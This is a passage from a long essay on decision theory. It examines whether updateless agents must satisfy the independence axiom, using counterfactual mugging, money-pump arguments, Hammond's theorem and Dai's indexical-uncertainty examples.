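Dominance does decide a symmetrical version of the case. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and also pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays gets $9,900 on both heads and tails. An updateful agent that takes the prediction as fixed refuses each time and gets nothing. Its refusal on tails requires a weight on heads below 1%, and its refusal on heads requires a weight on tails below 1%. No weights can meet both conditions, because they must add up to 1.

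Here the agent that pays ends up richer whichever side comes up, and even someone who scores agents after the coin has landed has to admit this. A defender of refusing can still say that Omega has already made its prediction, so refusing saves the agent $100. This is the familiar argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Utilities taken as given

The theorem requires a utility for each policy in each state. Within each state, the agent must therefore have complete and transitive preferences and value a mixture at the average of its parts. Its preferences must also be separable across states. The guest whose choice between tea and coffee on heads depends on what she gets on tails has no fixed utility for tea on heads. We can't write her policies as pairs of numbers, so the theorem doesn't apply to her.

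Demski tries to reduce these assumptions. He first derives the utilities within each state from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, then sketches a way to avoid assuming independence. He treats the agent's coin as part of the world, so that "first state, coin lands heads" and "first state, coin lands tails" become separate states. He argues that an agent that violates independence accepts a worse outcome for one result of the coin flip, when it could switch to the better one without losing anything elsewhere.

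The sketch assumes that one outcome is better on that side of the coin whatever happens on the other side. An agent that violates independence may deny exactly this. Splitting the states also removes the objection to C. If the agent takes A when the coin lands heads and B when it lands tails, the mixture yields the following:

| State | Coin | Mixture of A and B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Heads | 10 | 4 |
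| First | Tails | 0 | 4 |
| Second | Heads | 0 | 4 |
| Second | Tails | 10 | 4 |

The mixture is worse than C in two of the four rows, so it no longer dominates C. It is better only if the agent averages over the results of the coin, and an agent that cares about the worst of the four rows will still take C. So the theorem extends expected utility from known chances to uncertainty about the state, but someone who rejects averaging over known chances has no reason to accept the result.

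### Some weights, but whose?

The theorem guarantees only that an undominated policy is best for some set of weights. Those weights may differ from the agent's prior, and the agent may have found the policy without using weights at all. Jessicata made this objection to Demski's use of the theorem, and he mostly agreed. Her example was Nash bargaining, in which two parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains. That agreement also maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, but the parties didn't use that sum to choose it.

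The weights can also change from one menu to the next. An agent that can randomise might maximise its worst-case expected payoff. Offered only A and B, it mixes them equally, which is consistent with a weight of ½ on the first state. If we reduce B's payoff in the second state from 10 to 2, the agent takes A with probability ⅙ and expects about 1.67 in each state. That mixture is a best choice only if the first state has a weight of ⅙. An expected utility maximiser wouldn't change its weights because someone reduced a payoff, but we can detect the change only by comparing the agent's choices from both menus.

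Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) contains an example in which the agent has a prior and deliberately departs from it. An artificial superintelligence gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that humans value rainbows and that they value puppies. It will soon learn which is true. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and a universe full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. But each possible set of values is what Demski calls a "nosy neighbor", which cares just as much about what the machine would make in the other world. The main policies then have these utilities:

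| Policy | If humans value rainbows | If humans value puppies | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

A standard updateless agent always makes rainbows, even after learning that humans value puppies. Demski proposes choosing the policy by bargaining between the two hypotheses. The bargaining starts from what an updateful agent would do, which is to make whatever humans value, and selects the policy that maximises the product of the two hypotheses' gains. In this case neither hypothesis can gain unless the other loses, so the agent still makes whatever humans value.

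That policy is halfway between the other two, so nothing dominates it. It is a best choice only if the rainbow hypothesis has a weight of 9/19 (about 0.47), and even then it ties with the others. So the machine acts as if it had that prior, although what Demski calls its "honest prior" is ½. Neither an updateless agent that follows its honest prior nor one that bargains chooses a dominated policy.

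### Belief or concern

The theorem works whatever the weights represent, though it is natural to read them as probabilities. Duanmu and Roy define the weighted risk "irrespective of the interpretation" of the prior. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky at first calls the weights "utility-multiplying thingies", and intends to call them probabilities only after working out how they must behave. Demski points out that we can replace the states with people and the policies with collective decisions. The weights then represent how much each person counts, and the result, which doesn't require anyone to be uncertain, is close to John Harsanyi's theorem about utilitarianism.

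The weights also depend on how we measure utility in each state. If we double every utility in the first state, A becomes (20, 0) and D becomes (12, 6), while B stays at (0, 10). D is now best when the first state has a weight between 0.25 and about 0.43, instead of between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent makes the same choices, but different weights explain them. To read a weight as a probability, we have to know how the agent's utilities in different states compare, and we can't learn this from its choice of policy.

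Updatelessness gives a further reason to doubt that the weights are beliefs. After learning that Omega's coin landed tails, an updateless agent still gives the heads world a weight of ½ when it decides to pay, so the weight can't be its current belief about the coin. It could be the belief the agent had, or would have had, before the toss, or it could measure how much the agent cares about what happens in that world. In the discussion of *Geometric UDT*, Demski leans towards the second reading, saying that probabilities in updateless decision theory feel more like a "caring measure". Another commenter on *Complete Class*, cousin_it, goes further and uses a version of the theory with no probabilities, only a utility function over what happens in all the worlds together. If that function isn't separable, there may be no weights to interpret.

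How we read the weight on heads affects what we can say to an agent that refuses to pay Omega. If the weight was a belief about a fair coin, a weight below 1% was a mistake that the agent could have corrected by learning more about coins. If the weight is a degree of concern, the agent may know that the coin was fair but care very little about the world in which it landed heads.

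## Arguments from sequences of choices

The best-known arguments for independence show that an agent that violates it loses money over a series of offers. An agent that chooses a single policy can also face a series of offers, because its policy includes an answer to each one. These arguments can therefore apply to it even though it decides only once. Whether they do depends on how it ranks its options when a later offer arrives.

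### Paying before the coin and again after it

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses preferences like those the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. An agent prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million. But when both chances are halved, it prefers the 45% chance of $5 million to the 50% chance of $1 million. Halving the chances mixes each option equally with getting nothing, so the reversal violates independence. If getting nothing has a utility of 0 and getting $5 million has a utility of 1, the first preference requires $1 million to have a utility above 0.9, and the second requires it to have a utility below 0.9.

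To turn this into a money pump, suppose the agent holds ticket A and can exchange it for ticket B before a fair coin toss. Both tickets are worthless if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, A pays $1 million and B gives a 90% chance of $5 million. Before the toss, the agent pays a cent to exchange A for B, since it prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the coin lands heads, the agent pays another cent to change back, since it now prefers the certain $1 million.

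| | On heads | On tails |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | $1 million | Nothing |
| Accept both offers | $1 million less two cents | Nothing, less one cent |

With these figures, accepting leaves the agent worse off however the coin lands. The same is true for any fee small enough that the agent would pay it both times.

Garrabrant's objection applies to the exchange after heads, when the agent compares the tickets as if tails had never been possible. An updateless agent doesn't do this. It has three policies to compare from the prior:

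- Keep A, for a 50% chance of $1 million.
- Change to B and keep it, for a 45% chance of $5 million, less a cent.
- Change to B and change back on heads, for a 50% chance of $1 million, less two cents on heads and one on tails.

With the preferences above, the agent ranks the policy of keeping B highest. It pays one cent for a ticket it prefers, and if the coin lands heads, it turns down the certain $1 million.

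### Paying to avoid a later choice

As with the pump for cyclic preferences, an updateful agent can escape by looking ahead and refusing to pay for B. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* again rearranges the offers to prevent this. The agent now starts with ticket B. Before the toss, the exploiter offers to go away and leave it with B for a cent. If it refuses and the coin lands heads, he will offer to exchange B for A for free. The agent knows that it would accept, so refusing to pay amounts to holding A. It would rather have B less a cent, so it pays. The agent makes only this one choice before the exploiter leaves, and whether the coin lands heads or tails, it is a cent poorer than if it had refused both offers and kept B.

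The argument relies on a principle that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. Under this principle, which options are rational at a point in a decision tree doesn't depend on parts of the tree that the agent can't reach from there. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent can't reach tails, so what would have happened there must not affect its choice between the tickets. This premise makes explicit the step that Garrabrant rejects. An updateless agent compares "refuse, then keep B" with its other policies, finds it best, and keeps both the ticket and the cent.

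The pump also applies to an agent that predicts its later choices and plans around them, which decision theorists call a sophisticated chooser. *On The Independence Axiom* at first described such agents as immune to money pumps. Elliott Thornley, who wrote *There are no coherence theorems* under the initials EJT, pointed out in a comment that sophisticated choosers can still pay for what they could have kept for free, and the essay now has a note accepting this.

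So far the pump only shows that the agent shouldn't reverse its preference. Expected utility also forbids an agent that prefers A to B after heads from being indifferent between them before the toss. *Money-Pump Arguments* extends the argument to this case by making A worse, but by so little that the agent still prefers it to B after heads. Before the toss, the agent must prefer the original A to the worsened A. Since it is indifferent between the original A and B, it must also prefer B to the worsened A. This is a full reversal, so the pump works again. This extension assumes completeness, transitivity and a dominance principle. The pump against a full reversal needs none of these, so an agent with such a reversal can't avoid the pump by having incomplete preferences elsewhere.

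Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, generalises an older argument by Howard Raiffa that works directly on Allais's own gambles. A fair coin decides which of two choices the agent gets, and in each case we can charge it a dollar for the option it prefers:

| Coin | Option the agent prefers | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | $1 million for certain, less $1 | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
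| Tails | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing, less $1 | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people prefer the left-hand options by more than a dollar. Before the toss, a plan to take them whichever way the coin lands gives a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, minus a dollar in every case. A plan to take the alternatives gives the same chances without losing the dollar. No one who likes money could want the first plan when the second is available, however much they dislike risk.

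An updateless agent whose ranking respects stochastic dominance avoids the first plan, and it can still have all of Allais's preferences when it considers each pair of gambles alone. To conclude that those preferences are irrational, Gustafsson assumes that at every point the agent might reach, it won't follow a plan if it prefers what another available plan offers from that point on. An updateless agent meets this condition before the toss but may violate it afterward, because it doesn't reevaluate its plans then.

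### Hammond's theorem

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond derived independence from two conditions on how an agent behaves in different decision trees. His result covers every finite tree that can be built from a given finite set of states and in which each branch at a chance node has positive probability.

- The agent's choices depend only on consequences. If two trees make the same gambles available, its behaviour leads to the same gambles in both.
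- The agent treats a subproblem alike whether it faces it alone or inside a larger tree.

*Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) formalizes the condition about consequences and describes how the two conditions together let us infer an agent's choices between gambles from its choices in decision trees.

Independence follows in two steps. Suppose the agent picks X when it has to choose between X and Y alone. Now suppose it faces a larger tree, where it reaches that choice with probability p and otherwise gets Z. Since it treats the subproblem the same way, it still picks X, so the whole tree gives it pX + (1 − p)Z. Next, suppose it chooses directly between pX + (1 − p)Z and pY + (1 − p)Z, before any chance event. The same gambles are available as in the larger tree, so it must choose the same one. Its choice between X and Y therefore determines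 its choice between the mixtures, whatever Z is. If we add continuity, the agent acts at each stage as if it were maximising expected utility given what it knows. Showing that it uses the same utility function at every stage takes further assumptions.

Agents that violate independence have to give up at least one of the conditions. The updateless agent with the tickets keeps the condition about consequences. It makes the same choice whether it has to keep the ticket it picks before the toss or can still exchange it afterwards, because the same lotteries are available in both cases. But it doesn't treat a subproblem the same way as it would treat that problem on its own. It takes the $1 million if that is the only choice in its tree, and refuses it if the same choice comes after a coin toss.

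An updateless agent that maximises expected utility breaks this condition once we allow predictors. It refuses to give away $100 for nothing when that is the whole problem, but pays when the same choice is one branch of counterfactual mugging. Hammond's trees contain only choices and chance events, so this is no counterexample to his theorem, but it weakens the reason for accepting the condition. Someone who approves of paying Omega can't say that branches an agent can no longer reach never matter. They could say that such branches matter only when the agent's action affects what happens in them. Without a predictor, its action after heads doesn't affect what a ticket pays on tails, so this reply would restore the condition for Hammond's trees. But it would also assume separability between heads and tails, which is close to what the theorem was meant to establish.

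The same tension occurs when an agent is unsure of the probabilities themselves. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) notes that no rule for updating such beliefs can in general both ignore unreachable branches and preserve the best plan. The paper's rule ignores unreachable branches but sometimes abandons the plan. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff, whose work the paper discusses, preserve the plan and let the update rule depend on the decision problem. An agent can ignore unreachable branches and still preserve the plan if its initial beliefs have a special form.

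### Resolute choice and risks already borne

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defended resolute agents, which consider the whole decision tree, choose the plan they like best, and carry it out even where a fresh evaluation would favour something else. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) quotes his description of this as a cooperative arrangement between the agent's present and future selves. The paper treats the psychological feasibility of this arrangement as a fundamental problem, since a later self may see no reason to cooperate. It therefore gives each self preferences only about what can still happen, and looks for a compromise among the selves.

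The economist Mark Machina offered a different defence in 1989. He thought that if an agent violates independence when it plans, it is a mistake to evaluate the rest of the tree as if the other branches had never existed. The agent has borne the risk of those branches, and that risk can still matter to it after it has passed. When the coin lands heads, Machina's agent still combines each ticket with the 50% chance of winning nothing that it faced on tails. It prefers the resulting 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, so it wants to keep B.

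In the ticket example, McClennen's agent, Machina's agent and an updateless agent can all keep B. McClennen's agent does so because it planned to, although it has updated and might have taken A without a plan. Machina's agent doesn't need a plan because its present preferences favour B. The updateless agent keeps B because that policy ranks highest under the prior, and it would do so even if it had never considered the question before the toss.

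Counterfactual mugging distinguishes the updateless agent from the resolute agent and Machina's agent. In Nesov's version, the agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed tails, so a resolute agent has no earlier plan to keep. Machina's agent takes the heads branch into account but treats what happened there as settled when it compares its remaining options, so it counts paying as a loss of $100. The updateless agent pays because it doesn't treat the heads branch as settled, since what it receives there depends on its policy.

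### What following a plan guarantees

Planning protects an agent from the sort of loss in Yudkowsky's pump. To prove this, suppose the decision tree is finite and the agent knows all of it in advance. Each complete plan then leads to one outcome in each state. Let R be the plan of refusing every offer, which is always available, and let the agent pick a plan π that no available plan dominates. If following π left the agent worse off in every state than following R, then R would dominate π, which contradicts how the agent picked π.

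The proof works for any ranking that never puts a plan above one that dominates it, so it does not require expected utility or independence. It applies to resolute agents as well as updateless ones, as long as they follow the plan. Even Benja Fallenstein's *Why you must maximize expected utility* (2012) grants that an agent whose choice depends on the options it had earlier may never be money-pumped.

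The guarantee only rules out being worse off in every state. The agent may still be worse off in the state that occurs, as it is when it pays Omega on tails. The guarantee also doesn't rule out losing the dollar on Allais's gambles, because the better plan there gives the same chances of each prize without the fee but doesn't do better in every state. To avoid that loss, the agent's ranking must also respect stochastic dominance.

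Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, identifies another difficulty for money pumps, which need the same outcome to occur at several points in a decision tree. A description of an outcome has to include everything the agent cares about. If the agent cares about how it came to have $1 million, "$1 million after turning down a better gamble" can occur only at some points, so the tree for the pump may be impossible. Schwarz suggests testing decision rules on an agent that cares only about money. If a rule makes this agent lose money it could have kept, we have a reason to reject the rule for all agents. People on both sides of Newcomb's problem likewise draw general conclusions from an agent that only wants money.

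An agent fails this test if it violates independence and re-evaluates its options after each event. An agent with the same attitude to risk passes if it instead chooses its policy using its prior, at least in decision trees it foresees. So the test counts against violating independence only when the agent also re-evaluates its options after each event.

### Acting against one's preferences

Thornley's comment on *On The Independence Axiom* also raises an objection from *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose a resolute agent planned to keep ticket B and the coin has landed heads. If the agent still prefers the certain $1 million, keeping B means acting against its preference, which seems irrational in an agent that is trying to get what it wants. If it no longer prefers the $1 million, it has avoided the loss by changing its preferences, which does not defend its original ones.

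*Money-Pump Arguments* supports both halves of this dilemma. An outcome's description already includes everything the agent cares about, so if the agent prefers A all things considered, it has no reason left to choose B. The purpose for which it adopted the plan to keep B doesn't provide one, because the agent was then comparing keeping B with what would have happened without a plan. After heads, the alternative is ticket A, which it prefers. Changing its preferences would be a further option at the start, which the original tree doesn't contain. If we add that option, we can also attach a large enough penalty that the agent won't take it, and the pump works as before. The book makes the same point about an agent that removes its own ability to depart from the plan.

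The part of the argument about changing preferences does not apply to an agent that always ranks its policies by its prior, because its ranking is the same before and after the toss. Such an agent also needs no special act of adopting a plan, so the exploiter has no such act to penalize.

Whether the agent acts against a preference is harder to decide. It ranks a certain $1 million above a 90% chance of $5 million. But it can reply that it is choosing between policies, one giving a 50% chance of $1 million and the other a 45% chance of $5 million, and that it takes the one it prefers. The essay gives Thornley a similar reply about an agent that cares about the long-run growth of its wealth. It argues that this agent always wants to continue with its strategy, so it never acts against its preferences or changes them. To show that the updateless agent acts against a preference, we again need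 the updating step, which assumes that its preference between the tickets after heads is its preference between the lotteries they offer given heads.

The reply shows that the agent is consistent, but it doesn't give the agent a good reason to keep B. When an updateless agent pays Omega, it can cite the $10,000 that its policy earns in the heads world. Keeping B gains nothing in the tails world, where both tickets are worthless. If the agent cared about the two worlds separately, it would have no reason to refuse the $1 million. It has a reason only if the value it places on a sure $1 million on heads depends on what it would have received on tails. Some agents may care about risk in this way, but being updateless doesn't make them do so.

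Gustafsson would compare the updateless agent's choice to caring about sunk costs. He discusses an agent that prefers "A, having kept to the plan" to "C, having departed from it", and asks why a later choice should depend on a plan whose original purpose no longer applies. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* objects more bluntly that an agent which considers unreachable branches passes up an available choice that would satisfy its preferences better. Both objections assume that the choice should be judged from the present, which a defender of the updateless agent will deny. But the objections keep some force until the defender explains why anyone should want B after heads.

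### Thornley's claim about coherence theorems

Thornley objects to resolute choice, but he also denies that any theorem shows that agents will pursue dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximising expected utility. He reviews the results that people cite for this claim. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies, and neither do the theorems of Savage and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey. Dutch book arguments show that an agent can be led into a sure loss, but they constrain its degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

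The claim seems to have entered AI safety through a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro. According to EJT, the paper overlooks the completeness and continuity axioms, and its argument about choices between gambles simplifies one by Jerry Green that assumes every axiom except independence. Green claimed only "a qualified bolstering" of the case for independence.

EJT's own way of avoiding money pumps applies to agents with incomplete preferences. Such an agent can follow the rule of never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Suppose it has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule could force it to act against a preference only if it liked B less than A and C less than B. By transitivity, it would then like both B and C less than A, so if it had foreseen this choice, it would have taken A in the first place. So if the agent's strict preferences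 are transitive and it knows what offers are coming, the rule protects it from money pumps without ever requiring it to act against a preference.

This is why Thornley can reject resolute choice as a defence of violating independence and still deny that there are coherence theorems. After heads, the agent with ticket B strictly prefers the $1 million on an ordinary evaluation, while an agent following Thornley's rule has no preference against what it does. *Money-Pump Arguments* questions plans that an agent follows only where it has no preference against them, because it is unclear what would be wrong with departing from such a plan once the option that gave the agent its reason for the plan is no longer available.

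EJT is right that no theorem forces an updateless agent to satisfy independence, but the agent may still have a reason to satisfy it. The proof about undominated plans goes further, because it shows that an agent can violate independence and still avoid being worse off in every state.

### One real choice

Most arguments of this kind involve at least two decisions, even when the agent makes only one of them. The philosopher Brian Weatherson's Single Choice Principle involves only one. Suppose an agent will have a real choice at just one point in a problem, and will learn something before it gets there. It can decide now what to do if it reaches that point, or wait and decide then. The principle requires the two decisions to agree, because "What should I do if the coin lands heads?" and "The coin has landed heads, so what should I do?" look like the same question.

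Weatherson uses this principle against Lara Buchak's theory, a form of rank-dependent utility. Suppose an agent replaces each chance of doing at least as well as some outcome with the square of that chance. Three prizes have utilities of 0, 0.3 and 1. If a fair coin lands tails, the agent gets the best prize. If it lands heads, the agent chooses between the middle prize for certain and a second fair coin toss between the best prize and the worst.

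| | Middle prize on heads | Further coin toss on heads | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide before the coin lands | 0.3 + 0.7 × (½)² = 0.475 | (¾)² = 0.5625 | Coin toss |
| Decide after heads | 0.3 | (½)² = 0.25 | Middle prize |

The agent makes only one choice in this problem, but what it chooses depends on when it decides. We can find which weights avoid every such conflict by varying what happens on tails. If tails brings the worst prize, the agent's earlier and later choices always agree only if the weight of the product of two chances equals the product of their weights. Squaring each chance passes this test. If tails brings the best prize, the same must hold for the weights on the chances of doing badly, and squaring fails. Only a weight equal to the chance itself passes both tests, and that gives expected utility.

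Violating the principle leads to no money pump or sure loss, as Weatherson acknowledges, so the complaint is only that the agent gives two answers to one question. An updateless agent with Buchak's attitude to risk doesn't do this, because it ranks its policies by the prior and so tosses the further coin whether it decides in advance or after heads. Weatherson's argument applies to this agent only if an agent that decides after heads has to use the chances as they stand then. The updateless agent would take the middle prize if its prior had made heads certain, but that would be a different problem with a different prior, and requiring the agent to treat the two alike would be imposing Hammond's condition.

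In cases with predictors, the principle can even favour updateless agents, because an updateful agent would decide to pay Omega if it chose before the prediction but refuses once it sees tails.

### Offers that nobody foresaw

The guarantee for planners assumed that the agent knows the whole tree. Suppose instead that the agent pays a cent to exchange A for B before the toss, and that after heads a stranger offers to reverse the exchange for another cent. The agent's prior didn't include this possibility, so its policy doesn't cover the offer and the agent has to make a new decision. If it then compares the tickets by the chances given heads, it accepts and has paid two cents to get back the ticket it started with, as in Yudkowsky's pump.

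By the standard of *Money-Pump Arguments*, this isn't evidence that the agent's preferences are irrational, because the agent didn't know the whole arrangement in advance. Anyone can lose to an exploiter who knows more than they do. Still, the agent has lost two cents, and an expected utility maximiser with a fixed utility function wouldn't have lost them in this way. If it preferred B before the toss by enough to pay a cent, it would still prefer B after heads, without having to remember what could have happened on tails.

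The agent can get the same protection by treating a surprise as if it had been part of the problem from the start. After heads, it asks which response would have been best from the prior, holding fixed what it would have received on tails. It then compares a 45% chance of $5 million with a 50% chance of $1 million, as before, and keeps B. If it always does this, it only switches to plans that the same ranking places higher. As long as that ranking is transitive and respects dominance, its final plan can't be worse in every state than the one it started with. But it has to keep track of every branch that didn't happen, and fit each new offer into a prior that didn't include it. An agent that satisfies independence avoids this work in ordinary problems without predictors, which is a practical reason to satisfy it even if coherence doesn't require it.

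### Does updatelessness presuppose independence?

One commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* doubts that updateless decision theory conflicts with independence. The commenter argues that an updateless agent satisfies the axiom when it chooses a policy, because it has a numerical utility function over something other than single actions, though its individual actions may seem to violate the axiom. If so, Garrabrant couldn't use updatelessness against independence, since he would already have assumed independence in describing the agent.

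This is true of updateless decision theory (UDT) as Dai published it, since that version assumes expected utility. In the same discussion, Dai says that UDT came partly from asking about the independence axiom. In 2009 he argued that an agent's uncertainty about which of several copies it is doesn't satisfy independence, and he wrote up UDT two months later. But ranking policies by the prior doesn't require expected utility. A rank-dependent agent can do it while violating independence.

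The essay itself makes the opposite mistake. It says that the updating Garrabrant criticises is formally the same as the branch-by-branch evaluation that independence requires. But someone with Allais's preferences who updates on everything she sees violates independence, and an updateless agent that maximises expected utility satisfies it. Another commenter points out that keeping to a plan doesn't distinguish the two sides either, since agents that satisfy independence also keep to their plans. With the tickets, an updateless expected utility maximiser for whom $1 million has a utility of 0.95 keeps A throughout, because 0.5 × 0.95 is more than 0.45. The agent with Allais's preferences pays a cent for B and keeps it. Both follow the policy they ranked highest before the toss, and neither pays the pump a second cent.

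## Direct arguments about independence

Arguments from sequences of choices don't settle whether an agent that will never choose again should satisfy independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) distinguishes arguments for the expected utility formula from arguments for the axioms. An example of the first is the claim that people who maximise expected utility do better in the long run, and an example of the second is the claim that each axiom is an obvious constraint. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the axioms still need an explanation.

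### Choosing one lookup table

Benja Fallenstein tried to supply that explanation in a 2012 essay. *On The Independence Axiom* calls it the most rigorous defence of expected utility on LessWrong, but rejects its conclusion. Money pumps hadn't fully convinced Fallenstein, because an agent could limit its violations of an axiom to situations where nobody could exploit them. She argues instead that an agent must satisfy the axioms to have a consistent direction in which it is trying to steer the future.

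Ten years before Nesov's exchange with Garrabrant, Fallenstein also wondered why it matters what an agent would choose from options it will never have. Someone deciding how to save the world won't face a series of similar decisions. A perfect reasoner could write its response to every possible situation in a lookup table, and its only decision would then be which table to use. People can't do this, so she imagines that they have a "genie", an AI that can survey all the possible tables. They must write a formula that the genie will use to pick the best table, and the formula has to rank every option the genie might find available.

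This partly answers Nesov. Whoever writes the formula doesn't know which tables will be available, so they have a reason to want a complete and transitive ranking even though the genie will use it only once. But an agent that has already surveyed its tables and found the one it likes best no longer has that reason.

Independence needs a further argument, which Fallenstein introduces with a bet. Omega plans to flip a fair coin and invites you to bet on it by post. A correct bet on heads wins $10,000, a correct bet on tails wins $100, and a wrong bet earns $1. There is a 3% chance that Omega has since left, in which case it will cancel the game and probably send you a book. You would bet on heads if you knew that Omega was still around, and you wouldn't care how you had bet if you knew that it had left. Your bet doesn't affect whether it leaves, so you should bet on heads.

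She compares this reasoning with a rule about evidence. If H is a hypothesis and E is a possible result of a test, then

P(H) = P(E) · P(H | E) + P(not E) · P(H | not E)

If one result of a test with two possible results would make a hypothesis more probable, the other must make it less probable. Someone who expects the hypothesis to look more probable whatever the result should already consider it more probable. Fallenstein says that independence applies the same rule to how attractive an action seems. If one result would make an action more attractive than it seems now, and the other would make it no less attractive, the agent should already find it more attractive.

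### What a critic has to deny

The rule about evidence follows from the way probabilities add up. The value of an action needn't follow a similar rule unless we assume something about how the values of its parts combine. That assumption rules out the agent in Weatherson's example, who squares the chance of doing at least as well as each prize. After heads, this agent prefers the middle prize to another toss, but before the coin lands it prefers the plan that includes the other toss.

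To resist Fallenstein's argument, a critic has to deny that a policy always gets better when we replace what it offers on one side of the coin with something the agent would prefer on its own. The claim being denied is separability again, applied to parts that may themselves be gambles. The critic can point out that getting the middle prize for certain removes a ½ chance of the worst prize, but when the agent has an even chance of the best prize anyway, the middle prize removes only a ¼ chance of the worst one. An agent that cares about how likely it is to do badly may not want to give up as much for the smaller reduction.

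Fallenstein's bet doesn't show which side is right. Betting on heads gives the same chance of winning as betting on tails, with a larger prize. It therefore stochastically dominates betting on tails, so even the agent that squares its chances bets on heads. To test independence, we need a case in which neither option dominates the other.

The comparison with evidence also fits updateless agents badly, because no test result makes a policy more attractive to them. We can restate the argument without updating by asking how the agent would rank what each side of the coin offers if that were the whole lottery. But the critic denies that this ranking should determine how the agent ranks the policies.

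An agent can make a single choice between complete plans and still violate independence. Fallenstein's genie, which compares complete plans from outside time, would do so if it ranked its tables by the squaring rule and picked the highest. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that real agents make their decisions within time, but it concedes more than it needs to by granting that independence is almost trivially true for the genie.

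Independence also doesn't follow from the idea that only the final probabilities of outcomes matter. Fallenstein also assumes this, and warns that it isn't a mild assumption. The squaring agent satisfies this assumption, since it doesn't care whether a ¾ chance of the best prize comes from one toss of a device or several tosses of a coin. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists Reduction, the axiom that lets us multiply out the stages of a lottery, separately from Independence.

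Fallenstein doesn't think a consistent direction requires continuity. Someone might refuse to accept any extra chance of infinite torture, however small, to save a finite number of lives. She shows that, with finitely many outcomes, a utility function still describes this person's most important concern. The number of lives saved matters only when choosing between options with exactly the same chance of torture.

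### When both branches are real

In 2009, two months before he published updateless decision theory, Wei Dai argued against applying independence to some kinds of uncertainty. In *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, he first gives a reason to accept the axiom in ordinary cases. What an agent prefers in one possible world shouldn't depend on what happens in another, because only one of them is actual. This reason doesn't apply to what philosophers call indexical uncertainty, when an agent knows what the world is like but not its own location in it.

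In Dai's example, someone copies you while you sleep, and you and your copy wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works. You can't tell which one you are, and you and the copy will press the same button, so you press C.

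Suppose we treat "I get vaccine A" and "I get vaccine B" as outcomes, and being the original as an event with probability p. We also need to consider a fourth button that reverses C.

| Button | The original gets | The copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A |
| B | B | B |
| C | A | B |
| Reversed C | B | A |

Buttons B and C give the copy the same vaccine, and you prefer C, which gives vaccine A to the original. Button A and the reversed button also give the copy the same vaccine, but here you prefer the one that gives vaccine B to the original. Independence requires you to have the same preference between vaccines for the original in both comparisons. This holds whichever vaccine you prefer, so the argument doesn't assume that you prefer one to the other, contrary to a commenter's objection.

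Dai considers describing the outcomes globally instead, as "both of us get A", "both of us get B" and "we get one each". The conflict then disappears, but the probability of being the original no longer plays any role. If each vaccine has a 60% chance of working, independently of the other, pressing A or B succeeds with probability 0.6, and pressing C succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. An expected utility maximiser that chooses a policy for both rooms therefore presses C without violating independence. The example shows that we can't evaluate each room separately and then average, but not that an agent's ranking of policies should violate independence.

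Nesov replied that the problem affects every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can in effect trade with each other. He imagined a world that will contain either agent A or agent B, with equal probability. Each could produce more of what the other values than of what it values itself, so both expect to get more if each serves the other than if each serves itself. He concluded that independence is only an approximation, and that an agent should make one decision about its whole strategy. But this trade has the same structure as counterfactual mugging. An action in one world affects outcomes in others, but the agent's preferences about outcomes in one world don't have to depend on outcomes in another.

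Dai's reason for accepting independence is more vulnerable if the other worlds are real. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he suggests that a general decision theory should assume by default that every mathematically possible structure exists, since we can't rule this out. An agent that accepts this can't dismiss the tails world as merely possible. It might want at least one world to contain a cure for some disease, and so prefer to try different treatments in different worlds, just as you want different vaccines in the two rooms. Its preferences about one world would then depend on what happens in another, which gives it a motive to violate independence. An agent that thinks the coin's other side didn't happen has no such motive.

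The same essay explains what Dai meant when he called expected utility a temporary placeholder. In the general form of his formula, the probabilities express only the algorithm's uncertainty about mathematics, that is, about how the world-programs would run if it returned a given output. The utility function already covers how much each world matters and whether what happens in one affects the value of what happens in another. Expected utility was therefore a placeholder for a way to handle mathematical uncertainty, the only thing the general formula averages over. In a 2026 comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Dai said that, as far as he knew, how to handle this uncertainty was still an open question. He offered that as an answer to Garrabrant, who had found it odd that UDT uses expected utility at all.

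### A couple who prefer a mixture

Garrabrant calls his own alternative geometric rationality, and *unpacking geometric rationality* rebuilds it from smaller pieces. The theory allows an agent to contain several sets of preferences, each with its own utility function. To evaluate a lottery, we calculate its expected utility for each set and take the geometric mean of the results. With two sets of equal weight, this is the square root of the product of the two expected utilities.

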